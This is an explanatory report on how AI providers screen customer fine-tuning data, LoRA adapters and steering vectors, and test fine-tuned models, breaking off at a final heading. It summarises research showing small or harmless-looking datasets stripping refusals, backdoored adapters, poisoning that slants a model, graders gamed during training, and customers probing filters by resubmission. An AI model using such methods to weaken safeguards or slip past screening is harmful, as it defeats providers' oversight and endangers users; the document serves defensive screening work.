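# Screening customer-supplied changes to AI models before a provider runs them

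## What customers submit and what a provider can see

A large language model produces text one word-piece at a time, using billions of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text. Most businesses that use such a model send requests to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own hardware. Many providers also let customers change the model, for example so that it answers in an insurer's house style or sorts contracts by a law firm's categories. Anything a customer supplies to change the model is called a modification, and the model before the change is called the base model.

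Developers normally train a base model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A customer's modification can weaken those refusals or add harmful behaviour that the base model never had, and the provider then runs the result on its own machines. Screening means deciding beforehand whether to accept the modification. How well screening works depends a good deal on whether the modification arrives as training data, a small file of weights, or a single vector.

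### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The customer sends the examples and the provider does the training.

Usually the material is a set of example conversations, and Microsoft advises customers to start there for most projects. The company's guide to its Foundry platform, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, asks for a text file with one conversation per line. Each line holds a user's message and the reply the customer wants, often with a standing instruction to the model in front. In the sample file the instruction describes a factual but sarcastic chatbot, and the replies answer trivia questions correctly with a sneer attached. If x is the conversation up to the reply, and y₁ to y_T are the word-pieces of the reply, training adjusts the weights to reduce

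loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

which makes the customer's reply more probable, piece by piece. Anyone who reviews such a file should know one detail of the format. A customer can give an assistant message a weight of 0, and that message then serves as context only: the model does not learn to produce it. So the text in the file and the text the model learns to write can differ.

Microsoft and OpenAI both require at least ten examples. Microsoft says that ten are too few to change the model noticeably, while OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft accepts files of up to 512 megabytes. A reviewer can read a hundred conversations in an afternoon, but reading a file that large is impractical.

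Preference pairs are a second format. Each item has a prompt, a better reply (y⁺) and a worse one (y⁻). The usual training method, direct preference optimization, increases the quantity

[log p(y⁺|x) − log p_base(y⁺|x)] − [log p(y⁻|x) − log p_base(y⁻|x)],

where p_base is the probability under the model before this training. In words, the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. A harmful data set and a harmless one could contain exactly the same sentences here, and differ only in which reply carries the "preferred" mark. A content filter, meaning a classifier that scores a piece of text for harmful content, has to take account of the mark as well as the words.

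The third format replaces example answers with a scoring rule. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a method in which the customer sends prompts and a grader, a program that gives each answer a numerical score. OpenAI's system samples several answers to each prompt from the model, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The guide's worked example is a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict (yes, no, or needs review) and an explanation. A string comparison gives the verdict 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and a second language model scores the explanation between 0 and 1. The total is the average of the two scores, so a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation earns 0.5.

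Reinforcement fine-tuning leaves a provider much less to read, because the model writes the answers it learns from during training, after the customer has submitted the job. Microsoft's April update on fine-tuning (2026) uses a question about the capital of France as an example. In a file of example conversations, "Paris" is the assistant's reply. In a reinforcement file, it moves to a separate field, where the grader can compare the model's answer against it. Microsoft also allows graders written as code and graders that sit behind a network endpoint. If the customer runs that endpoint, the provider sees the scores but not the rule that produced them. Even when the provider can see the rule, it can't fully predict the result from it. Microsoft warns that scores can rise during training while the answers get visibly worse, because the model has found a way to satisfy the grader without doing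 the task.

### LoRA adapters

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a way to change a large matrix of weights without storing a new copy of it. Most of a language model's weights sit in such matrices, each of which turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. A LoRA adapter leaves W alone and supplies two thin matrices, B and A, so that

W becomes W + BA.

If W is 4096 by 4096, it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4096 and B is 4096 by 16, so each has 65,536 entries. Together they have 131,072, or 1/128 as many as W (about 0.78%). When the model runs, A reduces the 4096 incoming numbers to 16, B expands those 16 back to 4096, and the model adds the result to Wx. (Software often also multiplies BA by a fixed constant, which can be folded into B.) The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can change the output in at most 16 independent directions. That limit is one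 reason to hope that weight-space detection, which judges an adapter from the numbers in its matrices without running the model, can be of some use.

A whole adapter still contains a lot of numbers for a person to inspect. Suppose a model has 32 layers with four such matrices in each. Adapting all 128 matrices at rank 16 takes 16,777,216 numbers, the same number as in one of the original matrices, or about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number. None of these numbers has a human-readable label.

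Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* explains that an adapter works only with a compatible version of its base model, and that one running copy of the base model can serve several adapters, with each application selecting the one it uses. This makes adapters cheap to host, so a provider that accepts them should expect to screen many of them.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes no weights at all. As text passes through the model, each layer produces a list of numbers for every word-piece, the activations h. The customer supplies a list v of the same length, names a layer, and sets a strength α. At that layer the provider's software then computes

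h becomes h + αv.

If the activations are 4096 numbers long, v is too, which makes it 1/32 the size of the rank-16 adapter for one matrix. People commonly get v by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, averaging the activations over each set, and subtracting the rude average from the polite one. A positive α then pushes the model towards politeness and a negative α pushes it away. A large enough α will ruin the model's output altogether, so a provider that has tested a vector at one value of α can't assume the results hold at another.

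### What the provider holds when it must decide

| | Fine-tuning data | LoRA adapter | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hand | The examples, or the prompts and usually the grader; the training settings; after training, the new weights | Two thin matrices for each weight matrix the adapter changes, and a short configuration file | A few thousand numbers, a layer and a strength |
| Missing | What the model will learn from the material | The training data, the training method, often the maker's identity | The prompts behind the vector and the purpose of it |
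| Can a person read it? | Yes, if it is short enough | No | No |

In all three cases the provider also has the base model, so it can run the changed model beside the original and compare their answers. Microsoft does the LoRA fine-tuning itself, so a provider in its position has both the customer's data and the adapter weights, which it made under its own settings. It could also run any test that works on an uploaded adapter. A provider that receives only an adapter cannot run tests that need the training data, because nobody can reliably recover that data from an adapter.

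That advantage depends on the provider running its own training code, and this practice has started to change. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a public preview of Programmed Training on 24 November, in which the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the processors. A provider offering this can no longer assume that training uses the loss function in its own manual. It would have to review the customer's code as well as the data, and a reassuring data file would be weaker evidence of safety than before.

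### Three sources of harm

Some customers want a less safe model, perhaps to commit fraud or perhaps just because they find refusals annoying. Either way, they have a reason to make the modification look ordinary, and if the provider rejects it, they can alter it and try again. A published detection rate will probably overstate how well a check works against these customers if the researchers measured it on harmful data that nobody had tried to disguise.

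Other customers weaken a model's safety by accident. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce refusals, and nothing in the loss given above rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. For example, a retailer might submit a thousand transcripts of friendly, helpful customer service. A content filter would find nothing harmful in them, but because none contains a refusal, the training pushes the model only toward complying. This customer has nothing to hide and would generally want to know about the problem, so a report on what got worse, with a suggested repair, is a better response than a flat rejection.

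In the last case, a customer downloads an adapter from a public site and uploads it to a provider, unaware that its maker built in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Questioning the customer will not help, since the customer knows no more about the training than the provider does. Testing with ordinary prompts may not reveal the backdoor either, because they may not contain the trigger. The adapter can also spread to other customers. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), keeps a customer's models private by default, but the customer can publish one to a catalogue from which anyone with an account can deploy it.

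These motives do not correspond neatly to the three forms of modification. A data set from a stranger can plant a backdoor, as can an adapter, and a customer who wants fewer refusals could try any of the forms. A provider therefore has to consider which kind of customer each check would catch, as well as which kind of file it reads.

### Who accepts what at the end of 2026

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps, according to its *Deprecations* page. From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning could not create jobs. From 2 July 2026, the same applied to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027, active existing customers also lose the ability to create new jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI gave no reason in the notice, so the closure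 should not be taken as evidence about whether screening works.

Fine-tuning options have narrowed faster than those dates suggest. The reinforcement fine-tuning guide lists only one supported model, o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026, along with GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three models in the supervised fine-tuning guide. If both shutdowns went ahead as planned, reinforcement fine-tuning is already gone, but for the few weeks that remain, customers can still train GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on example conversations or preference pairs. Existing fine-tuned models, with whatever customers trained into them, will stay available for longer.

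Microsoft, by contrast, still offered supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning, depending on the model, when it checked its documentation on 29 October 2026 for its *AI on Azure* series. In May, supervised fine-tuning was available for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and for open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. That month Microsoft (2026) also made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, but only to customers whose requests it approves. This approval screens customers before they submit any file. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) told existing customers that they could keep training those two older models until at least the end of September 2026, and that from April no other provider would offer this.

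In October 2026, Microsoft put into preview a service that runs several adapters on one base model. The adapters Microsoft describes are registered outputs of Foundry's own fine-tuning jobs, so Microsoft has already had the training data. The service checks whether each adapter is compatible enough with the base model to run, but this check doesn't cover how the adapter will behave.

Customers can, however, import complete weights for certain open architectures into Microsoft's service through an integration with Fireworks AI, although the May 2026 version of this preview excluded LoRA adapters. Microsoft states that it does not evaluate the safety of models deployed this way and that customers alone are responsible for doing so. It does run safety evaluations on the OpenAI models it fine-tunes. If the provider can identify the base model, it can subtract W from the customer's matrix and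 study the difference. If the customer merged a LoRA adapter into the weights before uploading, the difference is BA, apart from rounding error.

Fireworks AI accepts adapters directly from customers. In October 2025 it required a weights file and a configuration file, which had to state a rank between 4 and 64 and name the matrices the adapter changes, from a fixed list. At those ranks, an adapter for one 4096 by 4096 matrix contains between 32,768 and 524,288 numbers. The required files included no training data and no account of how the customer made the adapter. A host that accepts adapters this way has the weights, the base model and whatever it can learn by running them together, which is the weakest position among the three big routes described so far.

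In late 2025, Amazon's Bedrock service used customers' data to fine-tune Amazon's Nova models and some models from other developers. It also accepted complete weights for certain open architectures. Google's Vertex AI used customers' data to fine-tune Gemini models. Both companies often revise their lists of supported models, so these details may have changed during 2026.

None of these routes accepts a steering vector from the customer. Someone who wants to steer activations generally has to run an open-weight model on hardware where they control the serving code. The large platforms can therefore consider screening as part of deciding whether to accept vectors at all, before any customer submits one.

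### Counting a check's mistakes

Most checks on a modification produce a score, and the provider picks a threshold above which it flags the modification for rejection or review. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of harmful modifications that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags.

Suppose a provider tests a check on nine modifications that it already knows to be harmful or harmless. The four harmful ones score 90, 80, 60 and 30. The five harmless ones score 70, 40, 20, 15 and 10. With a threshold of 50, the check flags three of the four harmful modifications and one of the five harmless ones, a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 25 catches all four harmful ones but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. Raising it to 75 eliminates false positives but misses two of the four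 harmful modifications.

A third number, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the check scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Pairing each of the four harmful modifications with each of the five harmless ones gives 20 pairs. The harmful modifications that scored 90 and 80 each rank above all five harmless ones, the one that scored 60 ranks above four, and the one that scored 30 ranks above three. The harmful modification ranks higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85.

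A check with a good AUC can still flag too many harmless modifications to be practical, because harmful ones are presumably rare among everything customers send. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 modifications in a year and 20 of them are harmful. At the 50 threshold, the check would flag 15 of the 20 along with 1,996 harmless ones, so a reviewer would find about one harmful modification in every 134 flagged. If the false positive rate were 1% and the detection rate stayed the same, the check would flag about 115 modifications, and roughly one in eight would be harmful.

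## Screening fine-tuning data

A provider can check a customer's training data before spending anything on training. The check normally starts with the file's format. A content filter then scores each example, and the provider decides whether to go ahead with training based on how many examples score over a set limit.

### From file to verdict

After the customer selects or uploads a file, Microsoft automatically checks that it has the right format. The check matters for safety because it establishes which text is the user's message and which is the reply the model will learn to write.

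The filter then gives example i a score s_ic for each category of harm c, such as violence or hate. The provider sets a limit τ_c for each category and flags the example if

s_ic ≥ τ_c for at least one c.

Filters use different scales. OpenAI's free moderation model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. Microsoft's general-purpose filter, Azure Content Safety, rates severity from 0 to 7, according to SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a third-party copy of a guide to fine-tuning on Microsoft's platform.

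The provider also has to choose which text to score. Suppose a user asks how to hurt a classmate and the reply is a refusal. A filter that scores the whole conversation might flag this good training example because of the question. A filter that scores only the reply can miss harmful examples, since "Yes, that would work" can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. It is better to score the reply with the question as context, and to record a separate score for the question.

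Finally, the provider needs a rule for when to reject a whole file. The strictest rule rejects any file with a flagged example. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless examples, independently of one another. A harmless file of 100 examples then has a 39% chance of rejection (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), and a file of 1,000 has a 99% chance. A limit on the share of flagged examples avoids this, but it lets the number of harmful examples grow with the file. At a limit of 1%, a file of 20,000 could contain 200 harmful examples and still pass.

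In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 5,000 examples, 5% of them openly harmful. Before training, Llama refused 82 of 100 harmful requests and Qwen refused all 100. Afterwards they refused 4 and 6. A 5% limit on harmful examples is therefore far too loose, though the experiment does not establish how low a safe limit would be. A provider can limit the number of harmful examples as well as their share, and have a person review files that come close to either limit. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune some models they have already fine-tuned, so the count should cover the whole series of jobs.

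### What Microsoft publishes about its check

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a filter that checks training data for four categories of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the filter finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails before training starts and the customer isn't charged. The customer gets a message with the names of the categories and a request to fix the data. Microsoft also tests the model after training.

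Customers can't change the thresholds. Some have Microsoft's permission to use looser content filters on a deployed model, but those settings don't affect the training check. Microsoft announced the check in May 2024. In *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, its employee AliciaFrame (2024) gave two reasons for it. Customers worried about removing a model's safety training by accident, and Microsoft wanted to stop people from doing so on purpose.

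The description omits the severity level, the filter's detection and false positive rates, and whether one bad example is enough to fail a job. An outside reviewer would need all of these. OpenAI publishes even less. Its fine-tuning guide explains how OpenAI tests the finished model, but not how it screens the training file.

The four categories also leave gaps. For example, a file of fraudulent payment requests would not obviously fit any of them. By comparison, the 13 categories in OpenAI's test of the finished model include advice on how to commit illicit acts.

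It is also unclear which models the description still covers. The page is undated and names only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Open Skill Index's list of Microsoft documentation puts it in the section for "classic" Foundry. Newer models evidently still undergo some form of data check, since SkillsMP's guide covers GPT-4.1 and includes a tool for customers whose files fail such a check. Whether the check uses the same categories and thresholds is not public.

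Microsoft protects confidential data by running the evaluation in a workspace dedicated to the customer, not storing the training data as part of the evaluation, and keeping only the final verdict on whether the customer can deploy the model. But a provider that keeps only verdicts cannot later count its mistakes or find out which old files a new version of the filter would have caught.

### Rejections that customers dispute

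The best public evidence of false positives comes from individual reports on support forums, about files that outsiders have not seen. People whose files pass screening have little reason to post, so the reports can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, but they do give some idea of what goes wrong.

*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), posted in February, describes a file of training data for a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft's check rejected the file for "violence (70)", where 70 is probably the number of flagged lines. The classifier needed the violent examples, so they could not be deleted. Ayala's organisation had permission to change the content filters on deployed models and asked whether the same could apply to training, but nobody posted an answer.

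Several OpenAI customers tried to clean their files with the company's public moderation model before submitting them. The customer who started the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* set the threshold at 0.001 and found nothing to remove. OpenAI still refused the file for GPT-4.1 mini, although it had accepted the same data for GPT-3.5. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, another customer removed 17 flagged examples out of 900, and OpenAI still refused the rest. The academic who opened that thread was training a classifier of political discourse. When OpenAI's support staff suggested trying again, the academic submitted a public benchmark of political tweets, and OpenAI's system refused that too. Another participant in that thread got a file through only after cutting it from 120 lines to 15.

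These customers generally concluded that OpenAI was using a different filter from the public one, or a stricter limit. That seems likely, but OpenAI may instead have judged the file as a whole. Its refusal message says that the file either contains too many examples that break its policies or is an attempt to produce a model whose outputs would break them. The second ground could apply to a file in which no single example is over the limit, so passing the public filter doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* asked OpenAI whether it adds up risk across examples, and got no official reply.

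Screening data with one company's filter does not reliably get it past another's either. Cohen (2024) removed everything OpenAI's moderation model flagged from a file that included film and television dialogue, but Microsoft's check still rejected the file for violence (*OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*).

Sometimes the rules appear to change without notice. Lin (2025) reports in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* that Microsoft accepted a set of images, but when Lin resubmitted them a month later, its check flagged most as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. A moderator working for Microsoft replied that OpenAI had probably tightened its rules.

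Customers can be wrong about their own files, too. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a thread about OpenAI's image checks, wguo6358 complained that the filter had wrongly flagged almost 80% of a set of industrial photographs. Some of the pictures turned out to contain human faces, which OpenAI does not allow. Another participant reported about 100 wrong flags in 22,000 images, or 0.5%. The two figures also illustrate why the independence assumption above is too favorable to the filter. Mistakes cluster by subject, so a filter with a low average error rate can reject most of one customer's files.

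### Reducing wrongful rejections

A provider could exempt classifier data like Ayala's if software verifies that every reply in the file is one of a few fixed labels, such as "violent" and "not violent". The loss covers only the replies, so the model would not learn to write the violent text in the users' messages, and the check could ignore those messages. Training on labels alone might still weaken refusals, so the provider could also restrict the deployed model to those labels, which would leave it with little other use.

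Better explanations are harder to provide because a precise message that helps an honest customer repair a file also helps a dishonest one disguise it. A participant who answered for OpenAI in wguo6358's thread said the company had at first kept its error messages vague on purpose, to prevent abuse. But vague messages encourage trial and error. Customers in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* described splitting their files and submitting each piece to find the problem, which is also what a dishonest customer would do. It would make more sense to give line numbers and categories to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has verified, and to limit how often anyone can resubmit a rejected file. OpenAI already treats customers differently in some ways. The same participant said that only those at a high enough "trust tier" could train on images of people.

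Human review would resolve many of these cases, and it need not be expensive. If Ayala's file really had 70 flagged lines, a reviewer spending 30 seconds on each would finish in 35 minutes. The reviewer would need the customer's permission to read the data. Recording which version of the filter produced each verdict would also help, because a customer in Lin's position could then at least find out whether the rules or the file had changed.

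### The limit of scoring examples one at a time

Even a perfect filter for single examples would miss some harmful files, because the harm can lie in a pattern across examples. A lender, for instance, might submit a file of 2,000 polite letters to loan applicants, in which every applicant from one district is turned down. No single letter is harmful, and the discrimination shows only when the letters are compared.

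Li and colleagues deliberately produced a pattern of this sort. After they altered 1% of a training set, three small models gave positively slanted replies about a chosen politician roughly 70% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for similar subjects. The researchers had intended a negative slant. None of Microsoft's four categories covers praise for a politician.

Such a filter also cannot catch harmless data that weakens a model's refusals, like the retailer's transcripts described earlier. Researchers have known this since 2023, when a group from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that ten openly harmful examples were enough to override many of the models' safeguards, at a cost of less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. A content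 filter could have caught those examples, but the group also found that 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag had much the same effect. Popular, entirely harmless data sets weakened refusals too, though by less.

Both of those models are now old. Li and colleagues ran experiments on newer ones in 2026, and the results depend heavily on how the training was done. In a deliberate attack, ten harmless question-and-answer pairs cut refusals from 74% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 100% to 22% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The pairs covered everyday subjects such as building a birdhouse, so a content filter would have found nothing to flag. These figures may somewhat overstate the danger, because the researchers tested 50 harmful requests and identified refusals by their usual wording, so a garbled answer counted as compliance.

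Ordinary training on harmless data did not cause this damage. Li and colleagues also trained the same two models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, going through the examples once. Llama's refusals rose from 82% to 95%, and Qwen's fell from 100% to 99%, a difference of one request. The earlier finding about harmless data sets therefore does not hold for every model and data set.

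A filter that looks only at content would pass both harmless files, the ten pairs and the Alpaca examples, even though training on one of them ruined the models' refusals. A data check should therefore also cover the training settings. Li and colleagues suggest watching the training run and limiting overfitting, which is training so hard on a few examples that the model memorises them.

A provider that does the training itself can also constrain it. SaLoRA, one method that Li and colleagues tested, keeps weight changes away from directions that matter for refusals. It worked well when the training data was harmless, with refusal rates of 99% for both Llama and Qwen. When 5% of the data was openly harmful, the rates were only 16% for Llama and 12% for Qwen, compared with 4% and 6% without SaLoRA. Constraints like this can help customers who might weaken a model by accident, but they do not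 replace a filter for harmful examples.

### Judging the data set as a whole

Some methods compare the examples in a file with one another, or with a reference collection, instead of scoring each on its own content. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI describes such a check in its public guidance. (A provider could also have an automated agent read the whole file and look for patterns.)

The simplest method looks for outliers. An embedding model turns each example into a list of numbers e_i, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let μ be the average list for the file and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance of example i from the rest of the file is then d_i, where

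d_i² = (e_i − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e_i − μ).

Dividing by the covariance measures distance relative to the file's own spread. Fifty strange conversations in a file of 5,000 insurance questions would probably stand out. But the method would miss a file that is harmful throughout, because such a file has no outliers, and it would flag many harmless examples in a varied file. The method takes little compute, since each example needs only one pass through a small model.

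Another approach is to measure similarity to data that the provider already knows to be harmful. It can compare embeddings, or the base model's internal activations, or gradients. The gradient g_i of the loss on example i records how the loss changes as each weight changes. A small training step on example i changes the weights by −ηg_i, where η is the learning rate. If z is some other example, with gradient g_z, that step changes the loss on z by approximately

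−η g_z · g_i.

If z is a harmful request paired with a harmful answer and g_z · g_i is positive, training on example i makes that answer more likely. If z is a harmful request paired with a refusal and the product is negative, training on example i makes the refusal less likely, which can happen even when the example contains nothing harmful. Adding up these changes at several points during training gives an influence estimate, a prediction of how much each example contributes to a given change in the model's behaviour.

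Gradients can also be used to show how a file can do damage that a reviewer couldn't detect from any single example. Suppose a file has 1,000 examples, each with a gradient of length 1. Each gradient has a component of 0.05 in the direction that weakens refusals, and the rest is unrelated from one example to the next. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Each example's similarity to the harmful direction is only 0.05, too small to flag. When the gradients are added together, the shared components total 50, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel, to a length of about √1,000, or 32. The whole file's similarity to the harmful direction is therefore about 50/√(2,500 + 1,000), or 0.85.

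In real files, one customer's examples also tend to share a subject and a style, and the gradients for those add up too. If the shared subject and style contribute a component of 0.3 per example, the similarity for the whole file drops to about 0.16, although the push against refusals is still 50. A provider using this method should therefore check the size of the push as well as the similarity.

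Computing a gradient for every example takes about as much work as one pass of training. Storage can be a bigger problem. For the adapter with 16,777,216 numbers described earlier, one gradient takes 34 megabytes, so 10,000 examples would need about 336 gigabytes. Multiplying each gradient by a fixed random matrix can shrink it to, for example, 8,192 numbers, which reduces the total to 164 megabytes. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. More exact influence estimates also need the second derivatives of the loss, which a provider can only approximate for a model with billions of weights.

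Checks based on embeddings are especially likely to produce false positives. Crime fiction, a clinic's notes on self-harm and data for a violence classifier all resemble harmful text, so these checks might well reject the same customers that content filters reject now. Gradients depend on the reply the model has to learn, which should make it easier to distinguish a label from a harmful answer. But the formula above holds only for small steps, and a full training run can change the weights a lot.

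We can work out from the mathematics what these methods could detect, but not their detection rate on real customers' files. A provider can measure that rate by running the method on files it has already used for training and comparing the predictions with the refusals each model actually lost. It would need many files to be confident about false positives, because even if a check flags none of 300 files known to be harmless, its true false positive rate could be as high as 1%.

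### Preference pairs and graders

An ordinary content filter can reject customers whose preference pairs are meant to make a model safer. Microsoft lists safety requirements among the things that preference training can teach. A customer with that aim might submit harmful requests, each with a refusal as the preferred reply and a harmful answer as the other. A filter that scores all the text would flag every pair. The provider should instead score the two replies separately and worry mainly when the preferred one is more harmful.

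Refusals need separate treatment, because a refusal is harmless text whether it is marked as the preferred or the rejected reply. A pair that prefers a helpful answer to a refusal is reasonable if the request was innocent, as when a customer wants a model to stop refusing ordinary medical questions. If the request was dangerous, the same preference trains the model to comply. The provider therefore has to score the request as well as the replies, and count the pairs that would train the model to comply with requests it should refuse.

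Gradient methods adapt well to this format. Apart from a positive factor, a training step on a pair moves the weights in the direction

∇log p(y⁺|x) − ∇log p(y⁻|x),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Swapping the marks reverses the sign, whereas the embeddings of the sentences stay the same.

SkillsMP's guide warns that too much preference training can make a model repeat the same word over and over, especially on sensitive topics. It recommends one or two passes through the data, while Microsoft's default is three.

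When the customer sends a grader, the provider can still run a content filter on the prompts and any reference answers. According to SkillsMP, this data also has to pass Microsoft's content moderation, which may wrongly reject a prompt that asks the model to show its reasoning step by step, treating it as an attempt to extract that reasoning. Screening the data doesn't show which answers the grader will reward, so the provider needs to test the grader separately.

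One way to test the grader is to write several answers to the same harmful request, some that refuse and some that comply, and run the grader on all of them. If compliance scores higher, training will push the model towards it. The provider should include innocent requests as well, because giving every refusal zero might be sensible for a file of arithmetic problems. It should also check that the grader works. SkillsMP's guide describes a common fault in which the grader looks for the reference answer under the wrong field name and gives every answer zero without reporting an error. A reviewer who saw only those zeros might conclude that the grader does not reward harmful answers.

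A grader that runs on the customer's own server may behave differently during training than it did during the test, so the provider would have to keep recording its scores and compare them with the earlier ones. The provider can also apply its content filter to the answers the model writes during training. In August 2025, Microsoft began previewing a feature that automatically evaluates a reinforcement fine-tuning job at each checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Microsoft built it to let customers follow their progress, but a provider could use the same checkpoints to stop a job whose answers were becoming harmful.

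## Testing a fine-tuned model before release

After training, the provider can test the changed model, usually with a safety evaluation. This is a set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, and it measures how often the model responds harmfully. A few dozen harmful requests can expose damage that a data check misses, such as the damage caused by the ten harmless question-and-answer pairs in Li and colleagues' experiment.

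### What OpenAI and Microsoft do

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories: hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment, violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, self-harm instructions, self-harm intent, illicit acts, propaganda, advice, sensitive data and highly sensitive data. It defines the last three only as material that violates its policies. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test prompts.

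OpenAI tells customers to look for the details in the job's event log, under events of type "moderation_checks". Its API reference lists only "message" and "metrics" as event types, so a customer who writes software from the reference could miss the result.

The best outside evidence on OpenAI's process is *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), from Canada's National Research Council. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and two small open-weight models on harmless data. The open-weight models became more harmful and GPT-4o mini became less harmful. This suggests that OpenAI protects its models in some way during or after training, but the researchers couldn't tell how. OpenAI advises customers to run their own safety tests, but when the researchers did, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly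 because of ten test prompts about promoting political beliefs.

Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and looks for the same four categories of harm as in its data check. If the model produces harmful content above "an acceptable rate", the customer can't deploy it and doesn't pay for the training. Microsoft keeps only whether the model passed, so its records don't show how close a model came to failing.

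The test uses Azure's built-in safety metrics, which Microsoft describes in a transparency note for customers who test their own applications. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned for the purpose writes adversarial prompts, and another labels the answers by severity. The defect rate is the share of answers above a chosen severity. Microsoft says there that a person should review the results before deciding whether to deploy, but the check it describes for fine-tuned models is automatic.

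### Choosing the prompts

Scoring categories separately, as both companies do, is better than using one overall score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice that was partly or wholly harmful. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of misbehaviour, the overall score did not change, even though the models had clearly become worse on two of them.

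How well a category tests a model depends on the prompts in it. Microsoft's metric for hate and unfairness covers some groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but not disability, sexuality or religion. Microsoft also says that the service works best in English, which is a problem for customers who train in other languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the effects of harmless training data in several languages. The safety of a model's answers in the training language could depend on how much online text exists in that language, but the effect on its English answers did not follow that pattern. A provider should therefore test in both English and the customer's language.

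The prompts should also include some harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything, or produces only gibberish after training, would get a perfect safety score. A provider also needs some unpublished prompts, since published ones may turn up in training data, and it can add others tailored to the submitted data.

### Judging the answers

Another language model normally scores the answers, because a provider can't pay people to read them all. These judges don't always agree. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two models sort the same answers into refusals, partial answers and compliance, and they agreed on 89.1%. Microsoft compared its automated labels with people's on 500 English texts for each type of harm. It reports high agreement on self-harm and sexual content and lower agreement on violence and hate, but doesn't give the rates. The gap was partly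 due to the people and the model using different versions of the guidelines.

A judge can label replies consistently and still be wrong. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice, and it contributed little of the noise in the results. Yet it recognised only 77% of a set of medical answers that other researchers had deliberately made harmful. Asking more questions would reduce the noise but not correct this error. A model could therefore pass a fixed limit on harmful answers while giving more of them than the limit allows. If the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from two models, both measured rates fall by the same proportion, so a comparison would still show an increase, but a smaller one.

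The provider also has to decide what counts as a failure. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 unsafe requests, and counted every answer that fulfilled the request as a failure. One prompt asked for political insults to use at a family dinner. A fine-tuned Llama model replied with a bland sentence about the economy, a fine-tuned Mistral model replied with abuse, and the judge counted both as failures. A separate toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Counting both is the cautious choice for a pass mark, since the first answer may be bland only because the model is weak. The toxicity score is useful for deciding which failures a person should read first.

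### A fixed limit or a comparison

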